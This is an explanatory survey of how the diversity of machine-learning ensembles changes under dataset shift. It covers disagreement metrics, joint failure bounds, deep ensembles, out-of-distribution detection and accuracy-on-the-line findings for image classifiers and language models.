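# Ensemble diversity under dataset shift: whether AI models disagree more or fail together on unfamiliar inputs

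## What ensemble diversity is and how it is measured

An ensemble is a group of models, called members, that do the same task and whose answers are combined or compared. A hospital might run five image classifiers on every chest scan and average their predictions, and a company might send one question to three language models and act only when they agree. Both depend on differences among the members, which researchers call the ensemble's diversity. Researchers usually measure diversity on data that resembles the training data, but the inputs a system receives in use often do not. Some researchers expect members to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, while others report that they fail together. Part of this dispute arises because one measure of diversity can rise while another falls on the same predictions.

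### Why members must err differently

*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of the ensemble back to Condorcet's jury theorem. If every juror decides correctly with the same probability above one half, and independently of the others, a correct majority becomes more likely as the jury grows. Similarly, if three classifiers each err on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, two or more of them err on only 2.8% of inputs, so a majority vote errs at most that often. If all three err on the same inputs, the vote still errs on 10% of them, and the extra classifiers don't improve accuracy. Voting can also increase error. In a two-class task, three independent members that each err 60% of the time produce a vote that errs 65% of the time, so a shift that raises members' error rates above one half can make voting harmful.

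Neural networks usually output a probability for each class, and most ensembles of networks average these probabilities instead of counting votes. The same logic holds there, and Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, give it an exact form. Their yardstick is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. On any input, the members' average score exceeds the score of the averaged prediction by exactly the ensemble variance, which is the spread of the members' predicted probabilities on that input. Suppose a photograph shows a cat. One member gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1, the other gives 0.5 to each. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The averaged prediction, 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, scores 0.18. The gain of 0.08 is the variance, 0.04 for each class, and it would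 vanish if both members had answered 0.7. (Ensemble variance and the members' own average uncertainty together make up the ensemble's total uncertainty.)

These gains are over the average member, and beating the best member is harder. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested 30 language models on 356 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and had every possible group of three models (4,060 in all) vote on the answers. In every group, a weaker member correctly answered at least one question that the strongest member missed, but the vote beat the strongest member in only about 10% of the groups. That share was 19% when Kim picked the strongest member on one half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. The 356 questions were the ones on which all 30 models gave a readable answer, and they were easier than the 144 that Kim dropped.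 The result was similar (8%) when each group voted on every question that its own three members had answered readably.

### How members come to differ

The simplest way to get different members is to train one architecture several times on the same data and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The result is called a deep ensemble. A mixed-architecture ensemble combines networks of different designs.

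Most networks now in use start from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Developers first pretrain a network on a large general dataset and save its weights as a checkpoint. They then fine-tune it by continuing training from the checkpoint on a smaller dataset for the task they care about. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) did this with image classifiers in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, replaced the final layer with a random one sized for the new task's classes, and continued training the whole network. Language models go through the same two stages but are pretrained on a vast body of text.

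Pretraining usually costs far more than fine-tuning, so practitioners often fine-tune all members of an ensemble from one checkpoint. The members of such a same-checkpoint ensemble start with the same strengths and flaws from pretraining and can differ only through fine-tuning. In a separate-checkpoint ensemble, each member has its own pretraining run, so the ensemble costs several times as much.

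### Kinds of dataset shift

Inputs are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data and off-distribution when they do not. Dataset shift is any change in the source of the inputs between training and use. These shifts vary enough that a finding about one kind may not hold for another.

The mildest shift arises unintentionally, when researchers build a second test set by the same procedure as the first. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They drew new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images, because they could recover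 the ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. CINIC-10 shifts the data further by using pictures from ImageNet for the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

Synthetic corruption is a shift that experimenters create deliberately. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain the original test images with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog added at five levels of severity. The correct labels stay the same and each image's corruption level is known, which makes these datasets convenient for plotting diversity against severity.

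Researchers can't control real changes of place or time in this way, because many things change at once. A model trained on one hospital's scans may be tested on scans of different patients from another hospital's machines, or a model trained on one year's records may be tested on those of a later year.

A broken shortcut is a narrower kind of shift that is harder to catch in advance. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network that detects grass will score as well on any in-distribution test as one that detects cows. The two networks differ on a photograph of a cow on a beach. If all the members of an ensemble learned to detect grass, they will all miss that cow.

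The last kind of shift comes from optimising against a model. Developers of language models train a reward model on human judgements to score another model's answers, then train that other model to get high scores. Its answers move away from the ones people judged, and in particular towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Optimisation therefore selects for inputs that the reward model gets wrong, whereas fog appears in images regardless of a classifier's errors.

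### Measures of disagreement

Raw disagreement, written d below, is the share of inputs on which two members give different answers. With more than two members, researchers average it over all pairs. They can compute it without knowing the correct answers, so it works on live data, but it depends heavily on how often the members err. Two members without errors never disagree, and two members that each err at rate e can disagree on at most 2e of inputs. Kim measured disagreement as the share of questions that exactly one of two models got right. In Kim's 4,060 groups, the best member's accuracy and the average accuracy together accounted for 92% of the variation in how the groups ranked on this measure.

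Error-normalised disagreement corrects for this by dividing raw disagreement by the members' error rate. The choice of error rate matters a little when members differ in accuracy. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, divide by the error of the network they are comparing with a reference network, Theisen and colleagues by the average error, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues by the larger of the two. Theisen and colleagues also proved that the ratio caps the relative gain from voting in any ensemble that satisfies a mild condition (roughly, that inputs on which a minority of members err are at least as common as inputs on which an equally large majority do). A ratio of 0.3 means that voting can remove at most 30% of the average member's errors, however large the raw disagreement is. Their theorem guarantees a gain only at much higher ratios, above about 1.4 in a ten-class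 task.

Neither number shows how much disagreement to expect from members that have nothing in common. For that one needs an independence baseline. Take two members that each err at rate e on a task with K classes, let their errors be independent, and let an erring member pick each of the K − 1 wrong classes equally often. Exactly one of them errs on 2e(1 − e) of inputs, and there they always disagree. Both err on e² of inputs, and there they land on the same wrong class with probability 1/(K − 1) and disagree otherwise. The expected disagreement is therefore

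d_ind = 2e(1 − e) + e²(1 − 1/(K − 1)).

This is the equal-error case of a formula that Fort and colleagues derived as the best case for diversity, and the networks they trained from different seeds disagreed less than this formula gives. The formula is not a strict maximum, because members that never erred on the same input would disagree more, on a fraction 2e of inputs. Dividing the formula by e gives 2 − eK/(K − 1), so the error-normalised disagreement of two independent members falls from nearly 2 when they are accurate to 1 when they guess at random. A drop in this ratio under shift therefore does not by itself show that members have become more alike.

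The remaining measures concern only errors. Agreement when both wrong is how often two members give the same wrong answer on inputs they both get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use it because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. Their chance level is the 1/(K − 1) from above, or one third for a question with four options, although *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects that uniform figure because models favour certain answer positions. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) instead counts shared wrong answers as a fraction of all inputs, so its measure rises with the error rate even if agreement when both wrong stays the same.

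### Joint failure

The joint failure rate is the share of inputs on which both members are wrong, whether or not their wrong answers match. It is the most important number for someone who keeps one system as a backup for another. Measuring it requires knowing the correct answer for each input, but error rates and raw disagreement are enough to calculate a lower bound.

The argument takes two steps. Kim's voting study uses an exact identity: the average error of two members equals their joint failure rate plus half the share of inputs on which exactly one of them errs. Raw disagreement includes all the inputs on which exactly one errs, plus any on which both err in different ways, so it is at least as large as that share. Hence

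joint failure rate ≥ e − d/2.

In a two-class task, the joint failure rate equals the floor, because two wrong members must give the same wrong answer. With more classes, it is (2e − d)/(1 + g), where g is the fraction of joint failures in which both members give the same wrong answer. For given e and d, the joint failure rate rises further above the floor as g falls.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that for three or more members, pairwise error correlations cannot determine how often every member fails on the same question. If this all-wrong rate is 5%, no vote, and no router that picks one member's answer, can be right more than 95% of the time. For example, suppose three members take a four-question exam. In one case, all three get question 1 right, and a different pair misses each of the other questions. In a second case, all three miss question 1,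 and a different single member misses each of the other questions. In both cases, every member misses two questions and every pair shares one miss, but the all-wrong rate is zero in the first case and 25% in the second.

The exam also shows that a higher ceiling does not guarantee a more accurate majority vote. In the case where the three members never all miss the same question, the majority is right on only one question out of four. In the case where they all miss one question, the majority is right on the other three.

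### A worked example

In a hypothetical ten-class task, two classifiers each err on 10% of in-distribution inputs and disagree on 8%. After a shift, each errs on 40% of inputs and they disagree on 28%.

| Measure | In-distribution | Off-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each member | 10% | 40% |
| Raw disagreement | 8% | 28% |
| Error-normalised disagreement | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Independence baseline for disagreement | 18.9% | 62.2% |
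| Raw disagreement as a share of the baseline | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Joint failure rate | at least 6% | at least 26% |

Whether diversity grows or shrinks under shift in this example depends on the measure. Raw disagreement between these two classifiers more than triples, but their error rate quadruples, so disagreement divided by error rate falls from 0.80 to 0.70. For independent members, that ratio would fall proportionally more, from 1.89 to 1.56, so the two classifiers have moved very slightly closer to independence.

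Someone who relies on one classifier to back up the other is worse off under shift. The two fail together on at most 10% of in-distribution inputs, because neither fails more often than that, but on at least 26% of off-distribution inputs. "Diversity collapses" is a fair description of that change if diversity means having a second system that is right when the first is wrong. Treating disagreement as a warning catches only some of the errors. Whenever one classifier errs, either the other gives a different answer or both give the same wrong one, so the share of inputs with a shared wrong answer is at least e − d, the error rate minus the disagreement rate. This minimum rises from 2% to 12%, and disagreement gives no warning on any of those inputs.

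Real networks can behave in much the same way. Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers from separate checkpoints on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and tested them on clean and synthetically corrupted images. The single networks' accuracy fell from 84.5% on clean images to 57.5% on corrupted ones. Error-normalised disagreement fell from 0.83 to 0.79, a small drop given a spread of about 0.02 between runs. Multiplying by the error rates gives a raw disagreement of roughly 13% on clean images and 34% on corrupted ones, or about 0.45 and 0.50 of the independence baseline. These conversions are approximate because the published ratios are averages over many pairs and corruptions. By the same arithmetic, two such networks fail together on at most 16% of clean images and on at least about 26% of corrupted ones.

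## Image classifiers that differ only in random seed

Much of the belief that members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs comes from work on deep ensembles, whose members differ only in random seed. Researchers mostly measure this disagreement by ensemble variance or a related measure based on entropy. Neither measures how often members are wrong. Variance can rise while every member still predicts the same class, and it can stay near zero while all of them are wrong.

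### Why members might drift apart

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles as an easy way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. The method trains several ordinary networks with a loss function that is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, then combines their outputs. The main alternative was approximate Bayesian inference, which estimates a distribution over a network's weights instead of one best setting. Lakshminarayanan et al. tested deep ensembles on classification and regression tasks, including ImageNet.

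According to Abe and colleagues, this work is the source of the argument that members should disagree more off-distribution. Training pushes every member towards the same answers on the training images. Far from those images nothing pushes them together, so each member's predictions depend on chance details of its own training. Similarly, smooth curves drawn through the same four points spread apart beyond them. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that researchers tend to demonstrate the effect on toy problems with few dimensions.

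Experiments seemed to support this argument. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured how dataset shift affected the accuracy and calibration of Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods on classification tasks. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Abe and colleagues summarize this and related work as showing that deep ensembles kept more of their accuracy and calibration than other methods did and were less overconfident on shifted data. But this finding concerns the ensemble's averaged prediction, and it could arise because the members disagree more on shifted images or because each member becomes less sure on its own.

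Fort and colleagues offered an explanation of why changing the seed matters. The training loss can be pictured as a landscape, where each location is a setting of the network's weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill from a random starting point. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, networks from different seeds end in separate valleys with high ridges between them. Many approximate Bayesian methods explore the area around a single solution and so stay in one valley, which would explain why their samples differ less. Networks in separate valleys can still make related errors, since Fort and colleagues' networks disagreed less than the independence baseline.

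D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the problem this creates underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return networks with nearly identical in-distribution scores that behave very differently under shift. Suppose two seeds both reach 95% on the ordinary test set, but one scores 70% and the other 60% on a stress test, a set of inputs built to probe a particular shift. Then on at least 10% of the stress-test inputs, the first network is right and the second is wrong, so the two disagree. Unequal stress-test scores guarantee some disagreement, but they put little limit on joint failure. The weaker network might miss everything the stronger one misses, in which case both fail on 30% of the stress test.

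### Two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty

To find out whether disagreement or the members' own doubt makes an ensemble less confident under shift, one has to separate the two. Abe and colleagues do this with a simple measure of uncertainty: one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities,

U(p) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²).

U is 0 when a prediction puts all its probability on one class. It reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/K, when the prediction spreads its probability evenly over all K classes.

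Now take a single class. The variance of the members' probabilities for that class is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Rearranged, this is

(average p)² = average of p² − variance of p.

Summing over all classes and subtracting both sides from one gives

U(averaged prediction) = average U of the members + ensemble variance.

For the two members that classified the cat photograph in the previous section, U is 0.18 (probabilities 0.9 and 0.1) and 0.50 (0.5 for each class), which average 0.34. The averaged prediction has a U of 0.42, and the difference of 0.08 is the variance. (If the tie in the second member happens to break towards cat, raw disagreement on this photograph is zero.)

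In this equation, total uncertainty cannot exceed 1 − 1/K, so the variance cannot exceed 1 − 1/K minus the members' average uncertainty. In a ten-class task, members whose average uncertainty is 0.8 have at most 0.1 left for variance. Members that are all close to guessing give similar, nearly uniform predictions, so large variance requires members that are confident in different answers.

### Comparing images at the same level of uncertainty

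If unfamiliarity itself makes ensemble members disagree, the variance among their predictions should be higher off-distribution even among images on which the single networks are equally unsure. Abe and colleagues tested this prediction using a five-member ensemble for each of ten architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet architectures ranged from the early AlexNet to the much deeper ResNet-101. The off-distribution images came from the re-collected test sets of Recht and colleagues (CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2), from CINIC-10, and from the corrupted sets CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

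Without any control, the variance tended to be higher off-distribution, as the original argument predicts. The difference almost disappeared when familiar and unfamiliar images were compared at the same level of average uncertainty across members. The curve of expected variance against average uncertainty moved by only about 1% for five WideResNet-28-10 networks tested on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, and for five AlexNets tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

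A hypothetical example shows how both findings can hold at once. Suppose an ensemble classifies easy and hard images. Easy images have an average uncertainty of 0.05 across the members and a variance of 0.01, while hard images have an average uncertainty of 0.50 and a variance of 0.10. If 90% of in-distribution images are easy, the mean variance is 0.019. If only 60% of off-distribution images are easy, it rises to 0.046. The mean variance more than doubles because hard images are more common, even though the variance for each kind of image stays the same. Abe and colleagues confirmed that the distribution of single-model uncertainty moved upwards on their off-distribution sets.

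They repeated the analysis with Jensen–Shannon divergence, an entropy-based measure of spread, and saw the same pattern. To see how often chance alone gave a gap as large as the real one, they pooled the familiar and unfamiliar images, shuffled them into two new groups, and refitted the curves, repeating this 100 times. For many combinations of network and dataset, the real gap was well within the range produced by chance.

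The statistic in this check adds up the gaps across all levels of uncertainty, so an excess of variance among confident predictions could cancel a deficit among uncertain ones. The result was also less consistent for synthetic corruption than for the other shifts. Abe and colleagues report a few sizeable increases under corruption, such as for a DenseNet-169 ensemble under the most severe Gaussian noise. They describe these as sporadic and inconsistent across networks, and they give more weight to natural shifts. I am less confident that the conclusion holds under heavy corruption.

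Once the uncertainty of the single networks is known, the variance between their predictions adds almost no information about whether an image is familiar. Researchers often take the members' average uncertainty to reflect ambiguity in the image itself, such as blur (aleatoric uncertainty), and the variance to reflect what the networks have not learned (epistemic uncertainty). Under that reading, unfamiliar images should produce more variance than their ambiguity explains, but on these test sets they mostly did not. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in using ensembles to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

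Variance still rises under shift in the uncontrolled comparison, and averaging the networks still helps. The finding does not show how often the networks fail together. An average of several VGG-11 networks, an older and simpler design, was 93.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 67.9% accurate on CINIC-10, so its error rate rose from about 7% to about 32%.

### Whether the control hides the effect

A reasonable objection to this test is that the shift also affects single-model uncertainty. If unfamiliar images make each network less certain and also make the networks disagree more, then comparing only images with equal uncertainty removes part of the effect the test is meant to detect. Similarly, a study of whether smoking harms health would miss part of the harm if it compared only people with equally damaged lungs.

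Abe and colleagues partly answer this with a demonstration. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a full distribution over possible curves, to 25 points between 0 and 5, then tested it from −5 to 5. Its variance was much higher on the side without data, even at equal levels of noise, so the test can detect extra variance when it exists. But the noise in that example follows the formula sin²(x) + 0.01, which takes the same values at −x as at x. The shift therefore leaves the control unchanged, whereas in neural networks the control changes too. The demonstration shows what an ideal model would do, but not whether single-model uncertainty is a neutral control for networks.

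The objection matters if the question is whether unfamiliar images cause networks to disagree more, and the uncontrolled rise in variance is the more direct evidence for that. It matters little to someone deciding whether to use five networks to get a warning signal. If one network's uncertainty already rises on unfamiliar images, and the variance rises only in step with it, the other four networks add little to the warning.

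A second experiment points the same way. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of similar accuracy (both about 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on CIFAR-10.1). For every image they computed how much each option improved the Brier score over a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Some correlation is inevitable, because both improvements start from the same baseline network. But the improvements were about as similar as those of two ensembles with matched performance, or of two single networks. Disagreement among small networks thus seems to mark images that a larger network would handle better, on familiar and unfamiliar data alike. (Abe and colleagues also found that ensembles' off-distribution accuracy was what their in-distribution accuracy predicted, which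 the next section takes up.)

### Detecting unfamiliar images by disagreement

CINIC-10 and the re-collected sets contain the same classes as the training data. Xia and Bouganis instead studied images that belong to none of the training classes, so every possible answer is wrong and a useful system has to detect them and withhold an answer. They trained five ResNet-50 networks from different seeds on 200 ImageNet classes. Their nine sets of unfamiliar images included photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, microscope images of colorectal cancer, and random noise.

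They measured disagreement by mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy. Entropy, like U, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, so this is the previous decomposition with entropy in place of U. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with random guessing giving 50%.

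| Uncertainty score | Average AUROC over the nine sets |
|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 86.0% |
| Mutual information (disagreement alone) | 83.5% |
| Members' average entropy | 88.1% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 88.2% |
| Energy of one network | 88.6% |
| Members' average energy | 90.2% |

Disagreement among five networks detected unfamiliar inputs less well than the entropy of a single network. The gap was wide on iNaturalist, where disagreement scored 82.0% and entropy scored 89.6%. Adding disagreement to the members' average entropy, which gives the entropy of the averaged prediction, changed the average result by only 0.1 points. Energy, a score computed from a network's raw outputs before they become probabilities, did better than any of the entropy scores, and averaging energy over the members did best.

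Xia and Bouganis's explanation follows from the ceiling on variance. Most unfamiliar images made the individual networks' predictions uncertain, and predictions that are all uncertain cannot differ strongly. Disagreement therefore failed as a detector on the images where single-network uncertainty worked well. When they compared images with equal average entropy, as Abe and colleagues had done with U, mutual information was again about the same for familiar and unfamiliar images, though it was slightly higher on textures.

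Xia and Bouganis propose that ensembles detect unfamiliar images better than single networks do because each member makes different detection mistakes. One member may overlook an unfamiliar image that another flags, so averaging their scores cancels some of these mistakes. In this account, the benefit still comes from diversity, but the members differ in which images they are unsure about, which a user will not see by checking only whether their answers differ.

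The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best of the entropy-based detectors. ImageNet-O consists of images that a trained ResNet classified confidently even though they belong to none of its classes. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the individual members were more confident on these images, which leaves room for them to disagree. They cite a similar effect in machine translation, where disagreement revealed when models confidently copied the input instead of translating it. Such cases matter for anyone who uses one system to check another, because a single network's own uncertainty does not reveal its confident errors. Disagreement can reveal them only if the other members do not make the same confident errors.

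### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

The experiments so far compare familiar with unfamiliar images for networks of a given size. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows that size also affects disagreement. It starts with a mathematically simple case, in which a large deep ensemble is split into smaller groups and predictions are averaged within each group. As the groups grow, their averages disagree less, because each approaches the average over all the networks that the training procedure could produce. If the networks have independent seeds, the variance between averages of M networks is exactly 1/M of the variance between single networks. For groups of ten, it is a tenth, whether the image is familiar or not.

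Kirsch took 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and split them in every way from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell towards zero on SVHN and became slightly worse at detecting those images. The networks still disagreed, but within the groups, and averaging each group's predictions hides that disagreement.

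Wider networks behaved similarly. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and varied the width of their hidden layers. As width increased, accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell both on the digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing and house numbers. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, so it acts somewhat like an ensemble itself, and an ensemble of wide networks acts like an ensemble of ensembles.

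To test this, Kirsch looked for ten different sub-networks inside a single wide network by learning which weights to keep in each. Together they recovered most of the mutual information of an ordinarily trained ensemble. This supports the hypothesis but, as Kirsch notes, doesn't prove it. The total uncertainty of the ten sub-networks was also worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original wide network.

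The drop in disagreement need not harm detection. In the MNIST experiment, wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from clothing, because disagreement fell most on the familiar digits and clothing still tended to produce more disagreement. But the overall level fell, so an alarm threshold set on an ensemble of small networks may be too high to flag the same unfamiliar images after an upgrade to larger ones. Results also vary by dataset. Kirsch cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection became significantly worse for ensembles of this type trained on CIFAR-10.

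Ensembles whose members disagree less can make better predictions. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues formed over 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. They measured diversity by the gain from averaging, the gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss. The best ensembles consisted of powerful networks that differed little, whereas the best ensembles of decision trees were the most diverse. Training large networks to differ more made the ensembles worse, as the section on shortcuts discusses. Someone choosing an ensemble for its average performance should therefore prefer strong members to diverse ones. For someone who needs a backup, low diversity is a drawback, because a small gain from averaging means that the members add little to each other on the inputs they get wrong.

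### Members that agree on familiar data by construction

Training five large networks takes five times as much compute as training one, so recent work looks for ways to get members that differ using less compute. Among these methods, Perturb-and-Correct (Quint, 2026, *Perturb and Correct*) is the most direct test of the original argument, because it is designed so that members agree on familiar data and remain free to differ elsewhere. It makes each member from one trained network in two steps. The first adds random changes to the weights of a hidden layer, which would normally damage the network. The second refits the next layer by least squares on a set of familiar examples, so that its outputs match those of the original network as closely as possible.

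A small example shows how such members can agree on familiar images but disagree on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a layer has two units whose values are equal on every familiar image, and the next layer adds them. A random change makes the first unit's value 20% larger. The smallest correction to the next layer's weights that restores the familiar sums changes them from 1 and 1 to about 0.90 and 0.92. The corrected network gives exactly the original sum on any image where the two units were originally equal, including unfamiliar ones, so the members agree on those images. But on an image where the first unit was originally 1 and the second 0, the original network gives 1 and the corrected network gives about 1.08. A different random change would give a different sum, so the members disagree on that image.

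Quint proves a general version of this. The correction leaves only the part of the change that the familiar examples do not predict, so an unfamiliar input produces disagreement only if it breaks the patterns in those examples. This makes the original argument more precise. Ensemble members disagree where the training data do not constrain their predictions, and an input can be unfamiliar to a person without lying in such a region.

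Quint's clearest evidence about disagreement itself comes from networks that predict the motion of simulated robots. Disagreement rose with the distance between an input's internal representation and those of the familiar examples, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for one robot and 0.75 for another. The relation also held within each level of shift. In a separate study with three levels of shift, the method's uncertainty separated familiar from strongly shifted data almost perfectly for three robots, with AUROC between 98% and 99.8%. For a fourth, a simulated humanoid, the AUROC was 34%, which is worse than guessing, because the method tended to be more certain about the shifted data than about the familiar data.

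Quint compared Perturb-and-Correct with a deep ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For unfamiliar images that resemble CIFAR-10, Perturb-and-Correct reached an AUROC of 91.6%, against 91.1% for the ensemble. For images less like CIFAR-10, the figures were 95.1% and 94.6%, a gap no larger than the spread between runs. The ensemble classified CIFAR-10 more accurately, at 96.6% against 95.6%. Perturb-and-Correct added at most about 100 seconds to a training run of 8,010 seconds, whereas training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds. Running 50 members takes the same amount of computation with either method.

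These image results do not isolate disagreement, because Quint scored images by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes the members' own uncertainty. The ImageNet experiment comes closer, since it compared the same random changes with and without the correction. The correction raised AUROC from 72.5% to 76.5% on the more similar unfamiliar images and from 84.4% to 87.9% on the more distant ones. A detector with no ensemble, which measures only how far an image's representation lies from the familiar ones, scored higher, at 78.8% and 92.6%. Xia and Bouganis likewise found that, for the narrow task of spotting unfamiliar images, a good score from one network can beat the disagreement of several.

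Members made this way would be poor backups for one another, because the correction fits them to the original network's outputs rather than the true labels. On familiar images they therefore reproduce its mistakes, and the rate at which they all fail together should be close to its error rate. An ensemble of networks trained from separate seeds has at least some chance of doing better.

In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) also derive ensemble members from one trained network. They start from a pretrained transformer, the design behind most current language models, and remove different attention heads (the parts that relate one piece of the input to another) to make each member. They report uncertainty estimates as good as or better than those of deep ensembles, with close to the computation needed to run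 one network. As with Quint's image results, good scores for the combined prediction do not show how much the members disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

Applied work has also become more cautious about the original argument. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) studied networks that replace computationally demanding engineering simulations, such as those of air flow around a car. They point out that ensemble disagreement involves no comparison with the training inputs, so whether members respond differently to an unfamiliar design must be tested in each case. If members converge on similar solutions, the ensemble's estimated uncertainty will be low even when their shared prediction is wrong. In the study's experiments, which included training on one car body style and testing on others, the ranking of uncertainty methods changed with the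 dataset and the criterion.

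## Classifiers with different architectures

The ensembles in the previous section combined copies of one design, but people who want more diversity often mix designs. A convolutional network scans an image with small filters, while a vision transformer relates patches of the image to one another, so the two might make different mistakes on unfamiliar images. Studies of hundreds of classifiers suggest that their mistakes differ less than one might hope. These studies mostly measure accuracy and agreement, which is the share of inputs on which two classifiers give the same answer (one minus raw disagreement). Together, accuracy and agreement give a lower bound on the joint failure rate.

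### Accuracy falls along a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 trained models, from logistic regression and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On most of the shifts they tested, the points lay almost exactly on a line, so a model's accuracy on familiar data nearly determined its accuracy on shifted data. This was not guaranteed, since two models that are both 90% accurate on familiar data could score 85% and 60% after a shift. The finding is known as accuracy-on-the-line.

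The fit is much closer on a scale stretched by the probit transform. The transform converts an accuracy into the point on a bell curve's horizontal axis that has that share of the curve's area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% maps to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 97.7% to 2. A rise from 95% to 97.7% is therefore a bigger step on this scale than a rise from 50% to 60%.

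On the probit scale, a line relating models' in-distribution and off-distribution accuracy had an R² of 0.995 on CIFAR-10.1, 0.996 on ImageNetV2, 0.990 on CIFAR-10 images with added fog, and 0.984 on fMoW-WILDS, a satellite-image task whose test images come from later years than its training images. Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or cutting its CIFAR-10 training set to as little as 1% moved it along the line. Old methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as modern networks. Better designs raised both accuracies together, and no design was unusually resistant to shift.

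### Why the points line up

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which such a line must appear. Inputs from two classes form two round clouds centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of

probit(accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves the centres by a fixed distance in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weights that were fixed beforehand, so this movement barely affects the classifier. What remains is

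probit(off-distribution accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(in-distribution accuracy).

If the shift reduces the distance between the clouds to 70% of its original value without changing their spread, the accuracy of every linear classifier that was 95% accurate falls to about 87.5%.

The derivation assumes that the clouds keep their shape. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction changes the shape of the CIFAR-10 data, and the R² for that corruption was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues added noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. The linear relationship can also fail if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift.

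This account treats each classifier separately, so it doesn't address whether classifiers err on the same images. Mania and Sra (2020) explain the linear trend by the overlap in classifiers' errors in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* They call models ordered if the stronger of any two is right on every image the weaker gets right. They prove that the accuracies of ordered models stay close to a line unless the shift greatly changes how often three models produce each combination of right and wrong answers.

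Without the overlap, the accuracies can fall off the line. In their example, three models are 60%, 70% and 80% accurate and err independently. A shift that is no larger, by their measure, than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 can change these accuracies to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The middle model then sits 16.3 points below the line through the other two. If the models were ordered, it could miss the line by at most 5.5 points.

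In practice, the more accurate of two classifiers tends to get right most of the images that the weaker one gets right. Mania and Sra compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and measured how often the weaker model was right while the stronger was wrong. This share was below 9% of images for every pair and below 5% for 76% of the pairs. It is also the most the weaker model can add as a backup, because the rate at which both models fail equals the stronger model's error rate minus this share. If the stronger model errs on 20% of images, both fail on at least 11%. Mania and Sra's measure of the shift to ImageNetV2 implies that the weaker model can add correct answers on at most about 14% of images there.

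The difference between the two explanations matters for anyone combining models, because under the first a neat line can occur even when members err on different images, whereas under the second the line is a by-product of members failing together. The pairwise comparisons support the second explanation for ImageNet models, but they do not rule out that the shape of the shift also plays a role.

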